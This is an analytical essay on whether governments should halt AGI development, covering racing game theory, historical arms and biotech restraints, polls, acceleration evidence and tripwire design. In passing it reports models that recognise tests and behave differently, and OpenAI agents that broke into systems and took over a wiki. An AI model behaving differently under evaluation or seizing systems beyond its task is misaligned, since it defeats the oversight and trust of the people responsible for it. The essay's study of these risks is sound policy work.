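An agreement is therefore possible only if both governments fear catastrophe, and even then it isn't guaranteed. A government that puts the risk at 1% will race whatever happens, and its rival will do better by racing too, even if the rival believes the risk is 20%. On this model, the less worried government decides the outcome, which makes Trump's doubts about the danger very important.

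There is an exception if competition itself makes AGI more dangerous, because two hurried developers take less care than one. Suppose the risk is 20% with one country racing. If a second would raise it above 28%, the worried country should drop out even though its rival continues. This is a better reason to stop alone than the hope of setting an example, but the country must accept that its rival will probably win.

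The purpose of verification depends on the risk. At a 1% risk, each country would like to sign a treaty and cheat, so inspections have to deter cheating. If both countries simply go back to racing when inspectors catch a cheat in time, cheating is worthwhile unless inspectors catch about 90% of attempts. If the country that is caught also suffers sanctions worth 10 points, catching 45% is enough. At a 20% risk, neither country wants to cheat if the other has really stopped, so inspections only have to reassure each country that the other has stopped. Chip controls might be good enough for that, even if a determined state could sometimes evade them.

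Some AI executives talk as if they were in the 20% column. A March press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Demis Hassabis as saying he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too.

The game leaves out several factors. AGI might bring new medicines to the loser as well as the winner, which would make stopping less attractive. A third country could undermine an agreement between the two players. Leaders also have their own interests, and a president who expects to leave office before any catastrophe may care more about this year's economy than about preventing one.

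### How earlier restraints worked

Sanders responds to the problem of rivalry by pointing out that Ronald Reagan agreed a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Despite deep distrust between the two sides, their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles led to the destruction of nearly 2,700 weapons, with inspectors on site, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019. But each side kept thousands of other warheads, so neither would have been helpless if the other had cheated. A country that stopped short of AGI might have no such protection if a rival cheated.

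The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a closer parallel because it stops countries from acquiring a weapon they do not have. John F. Kennedy worried in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Many of the others had an ally that promised to defend them, and the treaty offered them help with nuclear power in return for giving up the bomb. Inspectors can usually tell a power station's fuel from a bomb's. Harmless AI is harder to separate from dangerous AI, since the model that helps a company design medicines may also be the one a government fears. The treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, but a ban on AGI could not exempt any country if a single AGI could cause a catastrophe.

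Bill Joy relied on the example of biological weapons. The treaty banning them has been in force since 1975, and most countries appear to have kept it even though it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union's secret programme shows how much a large state can hide under such a treaty. Most armies gave up little, because germs act slowly and can infect the soldiers who release them, and nuclear powers already had a more dependable way to deter an attack. AGI, by contrast, would be useful every day to an army and to its country's businesses.

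Efforts to prevent human cloning have gone better. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and many countries soon outlawed the cloning of people. Nearly 30 years later, nobody is known to have cloned a person, even in the United States, which has no federal ban. But there was very little to gain. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, few parents want a clone, and countries don't fall behind others by forgoing cloning. A related restraint on human gene editing did fail once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

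In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments, which joined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the halt with safety rules, which were strictest for the riskiest work and still barred a few kinds of experiment. The American government turned the rules into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, when the feared accidents did not happen.

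Asilomar is the best precedent for a pause that ends in licensing, and that pause lasted only months. The biologists were a small community who mostly depended on public grants, so the government could enforce the rules by withholding money. Hardly anyone had yet invested in the technology. But AI companies have investors who expect a return, and a scientist who refuses to do the work can be replaced by another, or increasingly by an AI.

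Another example comes from a House of Lords debate recorded by Westminster Brief. Mary Warnock's committee proposed in 1984 that nobody should grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, long before anyone could. Britain put the limit into law in 1990, and other countries adopted similar ones. When researchers came close to 14 days in 2016, some began asking for a longer limit, and in 2021 the main international society of stem cell scientists dropped its blanket prohibition. Britain still has the limit. The rule was easy to accept while nobody could grow an embryo for that long, which supports deciding early, but it came under pressure as soon as it prevented an experiment that someone could do.

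These restraints mostly held where breaking them brought little profit or where countries had other ways to protect themselves. AGI promises both profit and military power. But like nuclear weapons, it is easier to restrict because building it takes scarce equipment from a few suppliers, and that is the main reason to think the nuclear record is relevant at all.

### What the public wants

Voters could change what governments are willing to do. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll found that most Americans oppose developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. In a milder question that spring, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed.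 People can want safety rules without wanting a ban, and the question left out what China might do in the meantime, so the result is weak evidence about whether Americans would accept the United States stopping alone.

People also oppose AI for reasons unrelated to losing control of it. Cappelletti cites a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 53% of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. These people might support Sanders's moratorium on data centres but drop their support if the centres ran on clean power.

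A poll for Hashim's publication, Transformer, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. That president will not take office until January 2029, and a halt will be harder to enforce by then.

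## Whether to act early or wait for clearer evidence

Governments that put off a decision about AGI will know more when they make it, but they will find a halt harder to enforce. Waiting makes sense only if they would learn something important and could still act on it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can easily change or stop it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, businesses have invested in the technology and customers depend on it, so controlling it is slow and expensive. For example, scientists did not discover that car exhaust was causing smog in Los Angeles until the 1950s, when millions of people already drove.

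Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, according to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He did not conclude that people should stop every new technology early. He recommended keeping several technical options open and avoiding decisions that people could not take in small steps. He distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. The biggest AI data centres have most of these features. He also thought competition made mistakes harder to correct, because rivals try to perfect the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

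His advice counts against racing to build AGI, but also against banning it forever, since people could not easily correct either decision.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, is more optimistic about the dilemma. Industrial countries have greatly reduced many kinds of pollution, even though regulators usually started late. They have also made flying very safe by building precautions into aircraft and airline routines. But the article says catching up late works only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. People who fear AGI think its harms would be sudden or irreversible. The article also counts AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many different activities. A rule for everything called "AI" can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work.

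The dilemma also assumes that harms appear as people adopt a technology, as *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out. But an AGI might do its worst damage from inside a laboratory, before it had any customers. The period when its harms were known but it was hard to control might then be very short.

### Option value

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose a government thinks AGI is equally likely to bring a benefit of 60 or a disastrous loss of 100. Building it now is worth −20 on average, so a permanent ban, worth 0, is better. But suppose a temporary halt loses only 3 and gives researchers time to find out which outcome to expect. The government can then build AGI if it is safe and ban it otherwise, which is worth 0.5 × 60 − 3, or 27, on average.

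This advantage depends entirely on learning something during the halt. If researchers have only a 10% chance of finding the answer, the halt's value falls to 0.1 × 30 − 3 = 0. A halt that also stopped safety research would be a poor way to keep options open.

Both sides can appeal to option value. Supporters of an early halt say that governments can lift a halt but cannot undo a disaster. Their opponents say that governments can always impose a halt later, and that a halt may be hard to lift because the agency enforcing it would have a reason to keep it going. A halt could also do irreversible harm if people died for want of a cure that AGI would have helped find.

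These losses are serious, but a later generation could lift a mistaken ban, whereas extinction is permanent. That favours a halt that has clear conditions for ending it and leaves the chips and factories in place, even though keeping them also makes the halt easier to break.

### A simple model of waiting

The choice between halting now and waiting a year depends heavily on whether a warning would come in time. In an illustration with invented numbers, a disaster causes a loss of 100 and a halt causes a loss of 3. There is a 10% chance that, during the year, AI reaches the point after which a halt would come too late. If AI is going to reach that point, there is a chance *w* that governments get a usable warning, halt in time and avoid the disaster.

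Halting now costs 3. The expected cost of waiting is

0.1 × (1 − *w*) × 100 + 0.1 × *w* × 3

The expected loss from waiting is the sum of the loss from disasters that arrive without a usable warning and the loss from halting after a warning. It falls from 5.15 to 1.27 as *w*, the chance of a usable warning, rises from 50% to 90%. Waiting is the better choice once *w* is above about 72%.

An early halt may fail, however, if a major country refuses to join or companies carry on in secret. Suppose it works only half the time, and a failure uses up the political support governments would need to try again. The halt still causes a loss of 3, and half the original danger remains, so the total loss is 3 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100, or 8.

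| Chance of a usable warning | Wait | Halt now, if it always works | Halt now, if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.06 | 3 | 8 |
| 50% | 5.15 | 3 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.27 | 3 | 8 |

With an unreliable early halt, waiting wins at both 50% and 90%. It loses only if usable warnings are very unlikely, below about 21%.

This result assumes that a halt after a warning always works. Frightened governments would probably cooperate more readily, but they would also have less time and more chips to find. If the late halt also failed half the time, the loss from waiting would be 7.65 with a 50% chance of a warning, only slightly less than 8.

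The model also covers only one year. If governments lift the halt after a year without having made AI any safer, they will have lost 3 and only postponed the same danger.

### How much time is left

The best public evidence on the pace of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration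 over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help rival developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

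If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Models improve through more computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes experiments and labour. If the two matter equally and the experiments do not speed up, the contribution of labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas first, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

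Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain, but *wunan's shortform* notes, citing earlier METR research, that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is more a reason for concern than a forecast, since a shortage of computing power or good ideas could slow progress at any point.

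Professional forecasters sharply shortened their timelines after METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Before the study, even those who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029.

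These forecasts have changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts. The large change came less than three months later. A government that planned to halt two years before AGI could hardly have known when to do so.

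Other evidence points to a slower pace. The scenario *AI 2027*, which several of the same forecasters wrote, describes AI going from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they thought 75% was closer. At 65%, the scenario's final stage would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or later if companies could not keep increasing computing power and staff as quickly. An older Redwood Research essay, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 6%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

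Faster progress makes waiting worse in the model. If progress doubles in speed, a 10% yearly chance of reaching the danger point rises to 19% (1 − 0.9²). Waiting then beats a halt that always works only if the chance of a usable warning is above 87%, up from 72%. Faster progress also makes a usable warning less likely, because governments have less time between the warning and the danger.

### Whether people would notice a warning and act on it

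A warning helps only if people notice it, believe it and act on it in time. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51%. For that chance to reach 90%, each step would have to succeed about 97% of the time.

Tests still show clearly that AI is becoming more capable. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3.5 could complete programming tasks that took a person about 30 seconds, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that took a person 12 hours. Tests are much worse at showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Once a model scores close to the maximum, the test can't measure how much more capable it is. A critic quoted by wunan says that models scored near the maximum on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, and that the tests provided little evidence against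 an imminent acceleration.

Some models can also recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave worse afterwards.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is not a reliable way to measure its effect. In February, Anthropic argued in a report that its models posed little risk from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support that claim. Anthropic had surveyed its staff, but METR thought the sample size and the way the company framed its questions made the answers weak evidence.

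The public sees even less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably think the pace had not changed, apart from one jump, but that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's internal models are included. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and develops its own successor. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

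The break-ins of 2026 show how people respond to a visible warning. Amodei gave the attack by OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown, and legislators proposed several bills in the following months. According to *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon also drew attention to the risks. The White House announced its Accord about ten weeks after OpenAI's alarm went off in July. That is quick for a government, though it is hard to tell how much of the response the break-ins caused.

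But no government ordered a halt. The Accord is voluntary, and even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of it would come too late for the swarm of agents that Amodei fears in 2027. Governments also hear about some incidents late. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known for months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki before telling anyone.

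Governments might not ignore a worse incident. The break-ins did limited damage, and many people saw them as faults in testing. A disaster that killed thousands would probably provoke a much stronger response, but such a disaster might come only after the danger point.

In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion article written before GPT-5, Tamlyn Hunt argues that AGI would probably turn into superintelligence "essentially overnight", leaving no usable warning. Hunt wanted a global pause on models like GPT-5 and wondered whether the sudden takeoff had already begun. Developers have since built GPT-5 and several stronger models, and people have learned a great deal from how they behave. So far, waiting has worked out better than Hunt expected. This is weaker evidence for waiting than it may seem, because even with a 10% risk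 of disaster, people would have come through safely nine times out of ten.

### Agreeing on tripwires now

Governments could wait but agree now on tripwires, measurable signs that would trigger a halt. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposed a version for companies, which would start measuring early signs that AI could greatly accelerate AI progress and pause if they saw them, unless they already had the necessary protections.

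The main advantage of agreeing in advance is that people settle what to do before the warning arrives. Suppose the chance of noticing the danger stays at 80%, but an agreement raises the chances of believing the warning and acting on it to 95% each. The chance of a usable warning then rises from 51% to 72%, almost exactly the level at which waiting becomes as good as a reliable early halt. To do better, governments would also have to improve the tests.

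People who disagree about the risk can also sign the same agreement. Those who think AI will stay manageable should expect the tripwire never to go off, so they give up little by promising to obey it, while those who expect a disaster get a halt when it matters. Agreeing is harder once a particular company is about to lose billions of dollars, as the history of the 14-day rule for embryos suggests.

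But companies could cross a tripwire without noticing or admitting it, and something like this may already have happened. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up.

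In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

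METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, nearly four months later, Anthropic was still saying only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed that threshold. At double speed, nearly four months would allow about seven months of progress at the old rate.

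This can happen without bad faith. When estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, a company can honestly conclude that it is just below 2, and it has strong commercial reasons to do so.

Companies can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with autonomous replication. Some changes are reasonable, because early thresholds may measure the wrong thing. But a company's commitment to a threshold is weak if it can change the threshold on its own. An agreement could require outside approval for any change and keep the old threshold in force until approval came.

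Governments could also require a halt unless the company can show that it is below the threshold. In the model, a halt is a loss of 3 and a disaster is a loss of 100, so halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of an imminent disaster is above 3%. A government that waited until disaster was more likely than not would act far too late.

A sensitive tripwire would often go off needlessly. If it did so in a third of safe years, false alarms would add 0.9 to the expected loss from waiting. With a 90% chance of a usable warning, that loss would total 2.17, still less than the 3 from acting early. The bigger problem is that after several false alarms, companies and voters might refuse to stop for a real one.

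An international tripwire would be even harder to set up. METR needed access to Anthropic's secret data to estimate its pace, and could publish only part of what it learned. The United States and China would each have to let foreign evaluators see similar data, or use something easier to count, such as chips, though they would learn less about what the models could do. Governments would also need the means to stop companies quickly. If they waited for the tripwire to go off before registering chips, training inspectors and passing the necessary laws, the halt might begin a year or more after the warning.
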